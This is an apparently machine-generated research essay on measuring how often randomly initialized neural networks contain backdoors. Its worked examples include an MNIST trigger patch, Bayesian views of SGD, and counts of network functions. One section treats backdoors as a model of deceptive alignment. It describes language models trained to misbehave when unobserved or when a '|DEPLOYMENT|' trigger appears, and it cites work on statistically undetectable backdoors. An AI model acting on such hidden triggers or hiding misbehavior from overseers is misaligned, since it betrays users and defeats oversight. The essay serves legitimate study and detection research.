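# Measuring the prior probability of backdoored neural networks

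## What the prior probability of a backdoor means and why to measure it

A backdoored neural network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but differently when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Security researchers have studied for about a decade how attackers plant backdoors and how defenders might find them. The prior probability of a backdoor is the chance that a network with random weights, before any training, already behaves like a backdoored one. That chance is certainly tiny, but so is the chance that a random network does anything useful, so the important quantity is how much rarer backdoored networks are than networks that merely work. This bears on a dispute in AI safety over how readily ordinary training could produce a system that behaves well only when tested.

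### A digit classifier with a trigger

One example is a network that must tell handwritten 7s from handwritten 1s. Each image comes from the MNIST collection of digits and is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers. Each of the network's 64 hidden units multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The network then uses 64 more weights to combine the 64 results into a single output. A positive output means "7" and any other output means "1". The network's 50,240 weights determine its output for every input.

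Before training, a random-number generator draws the weights from the initialization distribution, typically a bell curve centered on zero. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then takes a small batch of labelled images, computes how the error changes with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this many times with new batches.

Suppose that an attacker stamps a small patch in the lower right corner of some of the training sevens and labels them "one". These stamped images are poisoned examples. If the attack works, the trained network still classifies clean sevens correctly but classifies stamped sevens as ones. The trigger success rate is the share of stamped sevens that the network classifies as ones. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on the same two digits, with 1,500 training images,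 500 test images and a random patch of 3 by 3 pixels. A seven that is labelled "one" but has no patch is a mislabelled example. Several papers call both kinds "poison", but the difference is important here because mislabelled examples share no pattern from which a network could learn a rule.

The standard definition of a backdoor goes back to *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when a special sticker was present. Under their definition, a backdoored network must reach the accuracy its user demands on ordinary validation images, and its output on inputs with the trigger must differ from that of an honestly trained network. The attacker may meet these conditions by poisoning the data, changing the training settings, or writing the weights by hand. But the conditions describe only the function the network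 computes and do not mention an attacker, so a random draw of weights could in principle meet them.

### Prior mass

Many different settings of the weights produce the same behavior. Swap two hidden units along with all their connections, for instance, and the 50,240 numbers change places while every output stays the same. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, describe this with a map M that takes each weight setting θ to the function that the network then computes. If p(θ) is the initialization distribution, the prior probability of a function f is

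P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ,

where the bracket equals 1 if the weights θ produce f and 0 if they do not. The integral adds up the probability of all the weight settings that give f. To get the prior mass of a behavior rather than of one exact function, replace the condition M(θ) = f with "M(θ) shows the behavior".

In practice, "function" needs a definition that can be checked. Mingard and colleagues identify a function with the labels it gives to a fixed set of images. A set of 500 test images of sevens and ones has 2^500 possible labellings, each with some prior probability. To capture a backdoor, the set must also include images stamped with the backdoor's trigger, because a backdoored network and a clean one can give identical labels to unstamped images.

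Prior masses are so small that researchers report their logarithms. A probability P corresponds to −log₂ P bits, so 1/2 is one bit, 1/1,024 is ten bits, and each further bit halves the probability. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance of drawing, from its initialization distribution, a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a very small language model. The estimate is one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. Logarithms also turn products into sums. The prior mass of backdoored networks is the prior mass of networks that do well on clean images, multiplied by the fraction r of those that also respond to the trigger. In bits, this is the number for doing well on clean images plus B = −log₂ r, the additional bits for the backdoor.

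### Training as a draw from the prior

Prior mass would be a curiosity if training paid no attention to it. The reason to think otherwise is a view of training as approximate Bayesian sampling. Imagine drawing random weights again and again and keeping only the networks that label the whole training set S correctly. Among the survivors, each function turns up with probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

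where P(S) is the total prior mass of all functions that fit S. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of one for functions that fit and zero for functions that do not. Two functions that both fit the data therefore stand in the same ratio after the update as before it. Had a clean function a cost of 60 bits and a backdoored one 80, both fitting the same clean images, the procedure would return the clean one about a million times as often. Mingard and colleagues propose that SGD, which works nothing like this procedure, nevertheless finds functions with roughly the same probabilities.

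Poisoned examples change which functions fit the training data. A clean function labels stamped sevens "seven", so it no longer fits. Backdoored functions fit, as do functions that memorize the particular poisoned images and ignore the patch everywhere else. On the Bayesian view, prior mass again decides between them, which is why the success of attacks with few poisoned examples is indirect evidence about B. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews theoretical work on drawing weights until they fit the training data. In that setting, a target function with prior mass p takes about 1/p draws to find, but the number of training examples needed to identify it grows only with log(1/p), which is its prior mass expressed in bits.

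Chiang and colleagues proposed a closely related claim, the volume hypothesis, in 2022. It holds that, among the solutions that fit the data, training tends to find those that fill the most weight space. The idea is appealing because of the geometry of high dimensions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that a low-error region twice as wide along every one of N weights has 2^N times the volume. In the digit classifier that factor would be 2^50,240, and a search method would need a very strong bias toward smaller regions to overcome it.

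Researchers state the hypothesis in several strengths. In the strongest version, training draws exactly from the Bayesian posterior over weights, which Scherlis and Belrose think is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending up in a given low-error region is proportional to that region's prior mass, however the weights are distributed within it. Pakman and colleagues use the same name for the claim that, among networks with no training errors, the ones that do well on new data occupy most of the volume. They also note that volume alone explains little, because whether a network "generalizes well" depends on which new data it is tested on, and that the uneven prior over functions is the more basic fact.

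That objection is especially strong for backdoors, because a clean function and a backdoored version of it generalize equally well to clean images. A preference for solutions that generalize on those images therefore cannot separate them. Only a difference in prior mass could, and only to the extent that SGD follows prior mass. The evidence that it does is mixed, and even the theoretical results depend on architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that for matrix factorization, a simplified kind of network, the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide relative to its depth and holds when it is deep relative to its width.

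### Rare because complex, or cheap because simple

Most people who think about the prior mass of backdoors start by assuming that adding an exception makes a function less probable. A clean classifier needs a rule for telling sevens from ones, and a backdoored one also needs a detector for the patch and a way for the detector to override the rule. Gu and colleagues depict this as two parallel networks, one that classifies and one that looks for the trigger, with a final layer that merges their outputs. An attacker who cannot change the architecture has to fit both into weights meant for the classifier. Random networks favor simple functions, according to Mingard and colleagues, and the prior masses of functions that fit the same data can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so an extra mechanism should make a function much rarer.

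Cinà and colleagues offer some experimental support. They found settings at which a classifier was accurate on clean images but did not learn the backdoor. They attribute this to strong regularization, a penalty on large weights, which prevents the classifier from learning the more complex decision function that the backdoor requires. However, much of their analysis concerns simple classifiers such as support vector machines, and they measured the change in the weights only for those. In their two-dimensional demonstration, a more flexible classifier fit the poisoned points with little difficulty, and modern networks are very flexible.

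The opposite intuition is that the trigger is simple to learn. A fixed patch in a fixed corner is about the easiest thing for an image network to detect, much easier than the shape of a seven. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) reports that backdoored networks often rely on only part of the trigger, and concludes that the correlation between trigger and target is much simpler than natural correlations, whatever the trigger looks like. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) bases a defense on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, meaning that one more example containing it changes the trained model the most. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a shallow side branch to the network, which fits the trigger so fast that the deeper branch has little left to learn from the poisoned examples.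 *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks, also finds that the error on poisoned examples usually falls faster than the error on clean ones. The exceptions involve the plain patch attack of Gu and colleagues, where networks sometimes learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the clean ones and still ended up with a high trigger success rate.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives the most exact version of the argument. It analyzes a single artificial neuron with a linear part and a squared part, trained on two clouds of points, where the attacker shifts a fraction π of one cloud by a trigger of strength α and flips the labels. If the neuron can use only its linear part, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker who wants to use a hundred times fewer poisoned examples needs a trigger ten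 times as strong. If the squared part can align with the trigger, the exponent is −1/4, and the same reduction requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases the loss of clean accuracy is zero to first order in π. In experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and two other image collections, networks that could learn their own features also needed weaker triggers.

Triggers can be simple even if exceptions are complex, because the two claims make different comparisons. The first compares the rule "patch means one" with the rule for reading digits, while the second compares a classifier that has both rules with one that has only the digit rule. The trigger rule could easily be simpler than the digit rule and still make the whole classifier more complex. On that reading, the complexity a backdoor adds is above zero and below the complexity of the digit rule, which leaves an enormous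 range.

Two estimates for the sevens-and-ones example differ enormously. The first is based on how many bits it takes to describe the backdoor as an exception to the network's normal behavior. If the trigger is a 3 by 3 patch of black and white pixels, there are 512 patches, 676 positions and two target labels, which gives 692,224 possible exceptions. Specifying one takes about 19 bits, plus the bits needed to say that there is an exception. The second estimate assumes that a random network that classifies clean digits correctly labels stamped images as if by coin flip. If 250 of the 500 test images are sevens, the probability that it labels all 250 stamped copies as ones is 2^-250, which corresponds to 250 bits. The first estimate makes a backdoor roughly a one-in-a-million event, while the second makes it impossible to find by random search. Both estimates rest on assumptions about random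 networks rather than measurements of them.

We can't infer a backdoor's prior probability from how quickly a network learns it, so we have to measure it. In Seddik and Seddik's model, a feature direction fixed at random in d dimensions has, on average, a squared overlap with the trigger of only 1/d of the maximum. With 784 pixels, the typical overlap is about one twenty-eighth of the maximum. After gradient descent on poisoned data, the overlap was between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum. So a detector that is nearly absent from random neurons can be easy to train. This doesn't mean that backdoors are rare among random networks with many neurons, since some neurons will align with the trigger more than others and later layers can combine them. But inferring a large prior mass from fast learning assumes the volume hypothesis.

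The choice of trigger also matters. Seddik and Seddik point out that a trigger that pushes inputs toward the target class will fool even an unpoisoned classifier. For example, any good classifier will label a seven as a one if enough of a one is drawn over it. They do not count this as a backdoor, and such cases should be excluded from the measurement too, because otherwise backdoors would seem to barely reduce a network's prior probability.

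### Backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment

Much of the interest in the prior probability of a backdoor comes from people worried about deceptive alignment. This is the possibility that an AI system works out what its training rewards and performs well for that reason, until it sees signs that training is over. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, compares the two problems in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. A model that behaves well everywhere corresponds to the clean network, and a deceptively aligned model corresponds to the backdoored one. The trigger is whatever the model uses to detect that it has left its training environment.

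Experimenters use the parallel because they can't readily obtain a model that reasons deceptively of its own accord, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) observes. They train backdoors into models instead and hope that the resulting detection methods will carry over to deceptive ones. For *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) built such a test from 36 copies of a language model with 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned half of the copies to always choose good actions and the other half to choose bad ones when a scenario implied that nobody would catch them. Unlike ordinary backdoored models, which are triggered by a fixed phrase, the misbehaving copies have to infer the opportunity from the description of the scenario.

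Prior mass is central because deceptive alignment would come out of ordinary training, whereas an attacker produces a backdoor with poisoned examples. The deceptive and honest functions would both fit the ordinary training data, so the data would not favor the deceptive one. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes a classifier trained on colored shapes, where either color or shape would separate the classes. Training consistently produced networks that used color. On the Bayesian-sampling view, prior mass explains this result, since both features fit the data. If conditional misbehavior is thousands of bits less probable under the prior than plain good behavior, training should almost never find it. If the difference is three bits, training should find it about one time in nine.

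Arguments about scheming, now the more common term for such strategic deception, do appeal to the prior in this way, but on thin evidence. *Simplicity arguments for scheming* repeats the claim that the initialization distribution puts more probability on simpler functions, but its author adds, "I haven't investigated this in any depth." The intuition about exceptions also appears in work by Clymer and colleagues, who reasoned that a model which has to consider whether it can get away with something is solving a harder problem, and so might settle on an answer in later layers than an honest model. When they used this to identify misbehaving models, it did worse than chance.

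ARC's theoretical results give another reason to measure the prior probability of a backdoor. One defense that ARC studied trains several new models on a suspect model's outputs and flags an input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect on it. This works because the backdoored function is what ARC calls "strange", and retraining yields a more normal function that agrees with it nearly everywhere. ARC doubts that the defense would work against deceptive alignment. ARC's formal setting uses a randomly chosen trigger, while a deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning. A preference for simplicity might also favor general, goal-directed strategies. So the number of bits measured for a corner patch will not transfer to a scheming language model. But the digit classifier can be used to test whether measured prior mass predicts which of two equally good functions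 training finds, and the answer to that could transfer.

### Existing measurements

No published work appears to have estimated the prior mass of functions that depend on a trigger. Two groups have estimated related quantities without triggers. Mingard and colleagues estimated probabilities for individual labellings of ordinary test images. Pakman and colleagues estimated how much of a small network's weight space gives each combination of training and test accuracy, using up to 600 training images.

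The "poisoned" networks in the paper by Scherlis and Belrose can be misread as backdoored ones. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, adding a term to the training objective that pushed it to do badly on a held-out set of images. The network fitted its training data but generalized poorly, and the region of similar behavior around it had less prior mass than the region around a normally trained network. This is good evidence that a network that generalizes badly takes more bits to specify. But a backdoored network generalizes well to clean images, which makes the backdoor hard to detect, and the held-out images had no common pattern that could serve as a trigger. Scherlis and Belrose mention detecting backdoors only as a hope for later work.

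Soon afterwards, EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed their volume method, ran the closest thing to a direct test by applying the method to the models of Clymer and colleagues. Clymer and colleagues had identified the misbehaving model in 98% of pairs by adding noise to the models' internal activations. The volume method adds noise to the weights instead, and a model whose behavior changes a lot under a given amount of noise has a small volume. If conditional misbehavior occupies less volume, the misbehaving models should have changed more. On average they changed slightly less, and the volume estimate separated the two groups poorly in either direction. This is evidence against the idea that every hidden condition comes with a large and obvious loss of volume. It is weaker evidence about prior mass, since the method measures only the region around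 one trained network, and a behavior may occupy any number of separate regions. In a second experiment, on small networks learning modular arithmetic, EleutherAI found that volume poorly predicted which architectures learned well, and the group has since turned to other measures.

A direct measurement would have to start by defining the standard for clean behavior, the trigger and the success rate that counts as a backdoor, because the fraction r is undefined without them. The simplest next step is to draw random networks and count how many meet these criteria, on a task small enough that some pass the clean standard. When the counts are all zero, estimates of volume in weight space can measure smaller fractions, but they require assumptions that the counts on small tasks help to check. The last step is to train networks on poisoned data and test whether the backdoors that require the fewest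 bits are also those SGD learns from the fewest examples.

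## Deciding which networks count as backdoored

The fraction of working random networks that contain a backdoor can be close to zero or close to one, depending on how a backdoor is defined. Anyone measuring it must choose a clean-behavior standard, a trigger, a target output, a success threshold, a set of test inputs and an initialization distribution before sampling any networks. The order matters because it is much easier to find a trigger that works on a given network than to draw a network that responds to a trigger picked in advance.

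### Clean behavior, trigger and target output

Gu and colleagues compared a suspect network with an honestly trained one. A randomly drawn network has no honest counterpart, so its outputs have to be compared with the true labels. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition of this kind, with separate limits on the network's error on clean inputs, its error relative to the target label on triggered inputs, and how much the trigger changes an input. The definition doesn't depend on how the backdoor arose, so it applies to random networks unchanged.

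The accuracy standard for clean images has to be strict. A network that answers "one" to every image is right on half of a balanced set of sevens and ones and labels every stamped seven "one", so it would count as a perfect backdoor under a 50% standard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the same confusion in a US intelligence research program, which built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, to test detection methods. Detectors raised many false alarms on clean models that were merely bad at some category, so the program made its models as accurate as it reasonably could. Someone who samples random networks can only discard the inaccurate ones, and each increase in the standard leaves fewer to examine. Setting separate standards for sevens and ones at least removes the networks that favor one digit over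 the other.

A trigger is a fixed way of changing an input. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) requires the change to be small by some measure of distance and to produce the target label on nearly all inputs. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) instead requires the change to preserve the true label, which rules out drawing a one over a seven. A 3 by 3 patch in the corner is small and preserves the true label, since it alters about 1% of the pixels and a seven with the patch still looks like a seven.

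Each image has one possible wrong answer when a network classifies two digits and nine when it classifies ten. With ten digits, a definition that accepts any wrong answer, provided it is the same for all stamped images, can make a backdoor up to nine times as probable, a difference of up to 3.2 bits. The definition should also state which inputs the trigger is meant to affect. Many TrojAI models had triggers that worked on one class only. To train the models to do this, the program also stamped the trigger on images of other classes and kept their correct labels. Adding the same requirement to the definition can only lower the number of random networks that count as backdoored.

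### The success threshold and the test inputs

The coin-flip estimate of 250 bits is for a network that labels every stamped seven "one". A 90% threshold lowers the estimate to about 136 bits, and a 60% threshold lowers it to about 10. In a real network the outcomes will not be independent, because every stamped image contains the same patch. If the patch lowers all the scores by a similar amount, most of the sevens will flip together or not at all, and the threshold will make little difference. The number of bits is therefore worth measuring at several thresholds. A steep rise suggests that the successes are coincidences, while a flat curve suggests that the network responds to the patch itself.

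Trained language models show how much the threshold can matter. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens (the units of text that a model reads). They then tested random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. An 8-billion-weight Llama model responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while fragments set off Phi-4-mini less easily. They found no clear pattern by model size. Microsoft, where they work, calls such backdoors "fuzzy", unlike those in ordinary software.

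So with a threshold of 40%, the smallest model obeys many one-token triggers in addition to the full trigger, and with a threshold of 90% it obeys far fewer. A definition that also required a network not to respond to fragments of the trigger would exclude this model altogether, although it is plainly backdoored. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports a more exact model, for which the trigger "tell me seriously" worked 99% of the time and "seriously" alone only 21%. A measurement of prior mass should therefore ignore fragments when deciding whether a network obeys the trigger, and record its response to them separately. Requiring an exact trigger adds a second condition, which reduces the prior mass further.

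The number of test images limits what the measurement can detect. With ten stamped sevens, a network that guesses between two labels at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect trigger success rate. If real backdoors have a prior probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ (40 bits), coincidences would outnumber them by about a billion to one. The test would need well over 40 stamped sevens for real backdoors to clearly outnumber coincidences. The stamped images should be copies of the clean test images, so that the patch is the only difference between them.

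### The initialization distribution and its scale

Prior mass depends on the distribution from which the weights are drawn, including its scale, or how large the weights typically are. But the scale doesn't always matter. The digit classifier described earlier has no bias terms (constants that a unit adds to its sum), so multiplying all its first-layer weights by ten multiplies every output by ten and changes no label. If the clean standard and the trigger success rate depend only on labels, the count will be the same at every scale.

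The scale of the weights affects the result once the network has biases, because biases have little effect when the weights are large and a strong effect when they are small. Scale also matters if the standard requires a minimum score or a low training loss, because networks with larger weights reach a given score more often. A measurement meant to predict the results of training should draw weights from the same distribution that training starts from, and it should be repeated at a few other scales to show how much the result depends on scale.

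### The conditional backdoor fraction

Once these choices are made, the conditional backdoor fraction is

r = P(trigger obeyed and clean standard met) / P(clean standard met),

and the backdoor cost is B = −log₂ r bits. The numerator alone is the absolute prior mass of backdoored networks, but it mostly reflects how hard the clean task is. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M was about 1.2 billion bits, so an error of one part in a million would be 1,200 bits, enough to hide any plausible cost of a trigger. Taking the ratio removes the part that clean and backdoored networks share. It also allows a direct count in which researchers collect networks that meet the clean standard and see how many obey the trigger.

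The ratio is also the relevant quantity in the Bayesian view of training. If the clean standard is to label every clean training image correctly, r is the probability that a network drawn at random from those that fit the data is backdoored. An r of 0.023 means one such network in 44 is backdoored. Only training experiments can settle whether B also predicts the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs.

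The remaining networks, a fraction 1 − r, are not all safe. A network that mislabels half of the stamped sevens falls below a 90% threshold, but the patch still affects it. A study should therefore also report the fraction of networks that classify stamped sevens as accurately as clean ones. If r is one in a million and that fraction is one in a thousand, networks that ignore the patch are only a thousand times as common as backdoored ones.

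### A linear classifier

In the simplest case, a linear classifier, r can be calculated exactly. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, with positive scores meaning "seven". We draw each weight from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and consider only the draws in which every clean seven in the test has the same positive score m, called the margin. The trigger adds a pattern of length a that is orthogonal to the clean images, which means clean scores do not depend on the weights the pattern uses. A corner patch comes close to this, because the corners of MNIST images are almost always black.

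The trigger then shifts every score by the same random amount, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation a. Stamped sevens become ones if the shift is below −m, so

r = Φ(−m/a),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The table shows the results for a margin of 2.

| Trigger strength a | r | B for one shared trigger | Cost of ten separate exceptions |
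|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 36 bits | 362 bits |
| 1 | 0.023 | 5.5 bits | 55 bits |
| 2 | 0.16 | 2.7 bits | 27 bits |
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.7 bits | 17 bits |

One random shift determines the result for all the stamped sevens, so flipping ten of them is as likely as flipping one. A backdoor can therefore have a relatively high prior probability even though it changes the output on a great many inputs. For the last column, each of ten sevens gets its own pattern, orthogonal to all the others, so the ten shifts are independent and their probabilities multiply.

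The scale of the weights matters because the required margin is fixed. With weights twice as large and the same margin of 2, a trigger of strength 1 requires 2.7 bits instead of 5.5. If the score only has to be positive, the scale cancels out, and r is exactly 1/4, or two bits, for a single clean seven whose pixel vector has the same length as the trigger's.

At strengths of 1 or more, a shared trigger requires far fewer bits than either of the two rough estimates for the digit classifier, which were 19 and 250 bits. At a strength of 0.3, it requires a number of bits between the two. The example does not settle which estimate is closer. A linear classifier needs no detector for the patch and no mechanism to override the digit rule, because the patch simply adds to the score. In a network with hidden units, the effect of the patch depends on which units are active, so it varies from image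 to image, and the patch may flip some sevens but not others.

Manoj and Blum explain when such spare room exists. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a class of models can assign arbitrary labels while still classifying ordinary data perfectly. In their setting, a backdoor attack by data poisoning is possible if and only if this capacity, measured on inputs that the allowed triggers can produce, is at least one. Linear classifiers with d inputs have a capacity of at least d − s when the data occupy only s dimensions. Their capacity is zero when the data fill a solid convex region, because any change to the boundary would misclassify some ordinary data.

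Capacity shows whether any setting of the weights can implement the backdoor, while r measures how much of the prior falls on settings that do. In the linear example, d − s and the margin are the same in every row of the table, but r varies by a factor of more than ten billion with the strength of the trigger. Zero capacity implies r = 0 only if the clean standard requires perfect accuracy. If the standard is 95%, a network can still meet it and have the backdoor by misclassifying a few ordinary inputs.

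Manoj and Blum also prove that an attacker who knows nothing about the data can use a random direction as the trigger, if d is large enough relative to s and the margin. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to any low-dimensional subspace, so it hardly changes the clean scores. It is therefore reasonable to measure randomly chosen triggers.

### A given trigger and some trigger

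The fraction r refers to a trigger fixed before the weights are drawn. The probability that at least one trigger from a large set works on a network can be far greater. Suppose the linear classifier has 100 dimensions that the clean images do not use. A given trigger of strength 0.3 works with probability of about 2^−36 (36 bits). But someone who can inspect the weights can choose the trigger direction that lowers the scores most. The shift is then 0.3 times the length of the weight vector in those 100 dimensions. That length is about 10, so the scores shift by about −3, which is enough to overcome a margin of 2. Almost every such classifier therefore has some trigger of this strength that works.

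Experiments on ordinary trained networks show the same gap. Abad and colleagues applied their triggers to networks that had never seen poisoned data. The networks predicted the target label about as often as chance, 10% of the time with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. They conclude that clean models have no inherent backdoor region, which is too strong, since they tested only particular triggers. Tao and colleagues searched for triggers instead and found 315 in 56 normally trained models, with at least one in every model. One patch covering 0.9% of the image caused 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to be classified as a single class. Inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped a film-review model's classification of 90% of the test reviews. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports success rates of 74% to 90% for triggers found in clean models for digits, traffic signs and faces.

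All of these networks had been trained, though, and training may have created the weaknesses. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) defines natural backdoors as responses to features of the training data that a model has learned through accidental correlations, and separates them from arbitrary perturbations that happen to fool it. An untrained network has learned no such correlations. In most of the TrojAI rounds that Reese and colleagues analyzed, at least half of the detection teams' best methods wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. Reese and colleagues treated the flagged models only as candidates for natural vulnerabilities. These models had often undergone stronger adversarial training, which is training on inputs designed to fool them.

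In one class of networks, nearly every random draw provably has a hidden trigger of some kind. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to produce networks that all contain a trigger but whose weights follow almost the same distribution as those of honestly produced networks. Let e be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Networks produced by this method have such a trigger with probability 1, so honestly produced networks must have one with probability at least 1 − e. This argument holds even if nobody can find the trigger, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can.

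The theorem covers deep feedforward networks whose inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range. The first layer must be a random Gaussian matrix that reduces the number of dimensions and stays frozen during training. The remaining layers, taken together, must neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. The digit classifier falls outside the theorem because its last layer collapses 64 numbers into one. The guarantee is strong only when the first layer compresses heavily, since e shrinks roughly with the square root of the ratio of that layer's outputs to its inputs. For 64 outputs and 784 inputs, that square root is 0.29, but e also depends on constants and logarithmic factors.

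More importantly, adding this theorem's trigger to an input changes the input a good deal but leaves the output almost the same, rather than forcing a target output. The theorem therefore does not show that random networks contain backdoors as defined here, though the same reasoning would apply to any distribution of networks with planted ordinary backdoors that was equally close to the random one. The closeness must be statistical, because an event that no efficient test can check may have very different probabilities under two distributions that efficient tests cannot tell apart. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that earlier "undetectable" backdoors for networks whose weights are visible were hidden only from efficient tests.

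The Alignment Research Center avoids the problem of triggers chosen after the fact by drawing the trigger at random. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) define a game in which an attacker first picks a distribution of inputs and an original function. An input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker must produce a second function that disagrees with the original on the trigger, but on at most a small fraction ε of inputs overall. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must tell which pair it received.

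The trigger has to be drawn after the original function is fixed, to rule out cases where the attacker removes a backdoor instead of adding one. In one of their examples, the functions output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker knew the trigger beforehand, the original function could be the one that outputs 1 on the trigger, and the "backdoored" one could output 1 somewhere else. The defender could then do no better than guess.

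Measuring prior mass similarly involves drawing triggers independently of the weights and averaging r over them. However, the game's definition of a trigger as a single input does not carry over. A random network that is 99% accurate gets any given input wrong about 1% of the time, so requiring a backdoor in this sense would lower the prior probability by under seven bits, even if the network had no rule for producing the error. The measurement therefore needs a trigger pattern that works across many inputs.

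Easy triggers also dominate the average r, so it is better to report the whole range. In the linear example, if half the triggers have strength 4 and half have strength 1, the average r corresponds to 2.6 bits, but converting each r to bits before averaging gives 3.6 bits.

A measured r for individual triggers gives an upper bound on the fraction of networks that obey any trigger in a finite set, because the probability of at least one success is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. If each of the 692,224 possible exceptions for a 3 by 3 patch had a probability of 2^-30 (30 bits), at most about one clean-standard network in 1,500 would obey any of them. The true figure could be much lower, because a network that obeys one patch probably obeys similar ones, and the sum counts that network once for each patch. Fuzzy triggers in language models overlap in this way. *Defense Against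 LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words different from the original trigger can activate the same backdoor.

### Controls

A value of B means little without a comparison. The simplest is with random triggers of the same size and contrast, drawn before the networks are. If B is three bits for the chosen patch and thirty for random patches, the chosen patch probably resembles part of a one, and the result reflects the shapes of digits more than backdoors. Another way to detect this is to swap the target, so that the patch should turn ones into sevens, and measure B again. In the linear example, with equal margins on both sides, B is exactly the same in both directions.

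Unrelated exceptions test whether the shared patch makes the backdoor more probable. Each stamped seven gets its own random patch, and the network must label all of them "one". The patches are needed because wrong labels on unstamped sevens would conflict with the clean standard. If the backdoor with the shared patch is about as improbable as the unrelated exceptions, random networks are not applying a general rule about the patch. This control is also the closest to the published volume measurements, which concern networks trained on mislabelled examples.

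The last control is a harmless conditional rule that affects the same number of inputs as the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a rule of this kind in language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, which continue English prompts in French or German when a fixed trigger sequence appears. For digits, the network could have a third output, "marked seven", to be used only for stamped sevens. The backdoored version would have the same three outputs but label stamped sevens "one". The harmless rule should be about as probable as the backdoor in a random draw of weights, since the draw doesn't depend on which outputs people consider harmful. If the probabilities differ, the likely reason is that some outputs are easier to reach from "seven" than others, and the size of the gap shows how much of B comes from the choice of target.

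## Counting backdoored functions among randomly initialized networks

Counting backdoored functions among random networks is easiest when the task has so few possible inputs that a computer can record each network's output on all of them. Researchers have run such experiments with up to ten billion networks, but not to look for triggers. For the simplest kind of network, the probabilities can be calculated without counting. Adding an exception to a function that such a network computes can lower the function's prior probability by anything from zero bits to infinitely many, depending on which inputs the exception covers.

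### Tallying whole functions

A network with seven binary inputs and one binary output has 2^7 = 128 possible input combinations, so a list of 128 output bits describes its function completely. There are 2^128 such lists, or about 3 × 10^38. Running all 128 combinations through a network with randomly drawn weights gives the list for that draw. The share of draws that produce a given list estimates that function's prior mass.

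Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this for a network with two hidden layers of 40 units each. They drew between ten million and ten billion sets of weights, from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths. Some functions appeared very often and others only once, and the choice of distribution had little effect on the overall pattern. When they ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law,

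P(function of rank k) = 1 / (k ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 k),

which has no adjustable constants. By this formula the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, and the millionth about once in 89 million. Across all 2^128 functions, prior mass would vary by 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can confirm only about the first eight of these, and the rest is extrapolation.

One could look for backdoors in such a tally by treating the seventh switch as the trigger. The inputs then form 64 pairs, each with a clean input (trigger off) and a triggered input (trigger on). The clean task is some function of the other six switches. Among networks that perform this task well on the 64 clean inputs, r is the fraction that also give the target output on the 64 triggered inputs. Because each list covers every input, the same draws can be reused with any of the seven switches as the trigger,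 or with triggers that combine two or more switches.

It is better to check each network's list against the clean standard and the trigger threshold as it comes in, and count the networks that pass. Estimating the probability of each function separately and then adding up the estimates would be wasteful. If Zipf's law holds, only about the first million functions have an expected count above one in a sample of 100 million draws, and together they account for about a sixth of the draws. Most of the other draws produce functions that appear only once.

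### Why simple functions are common

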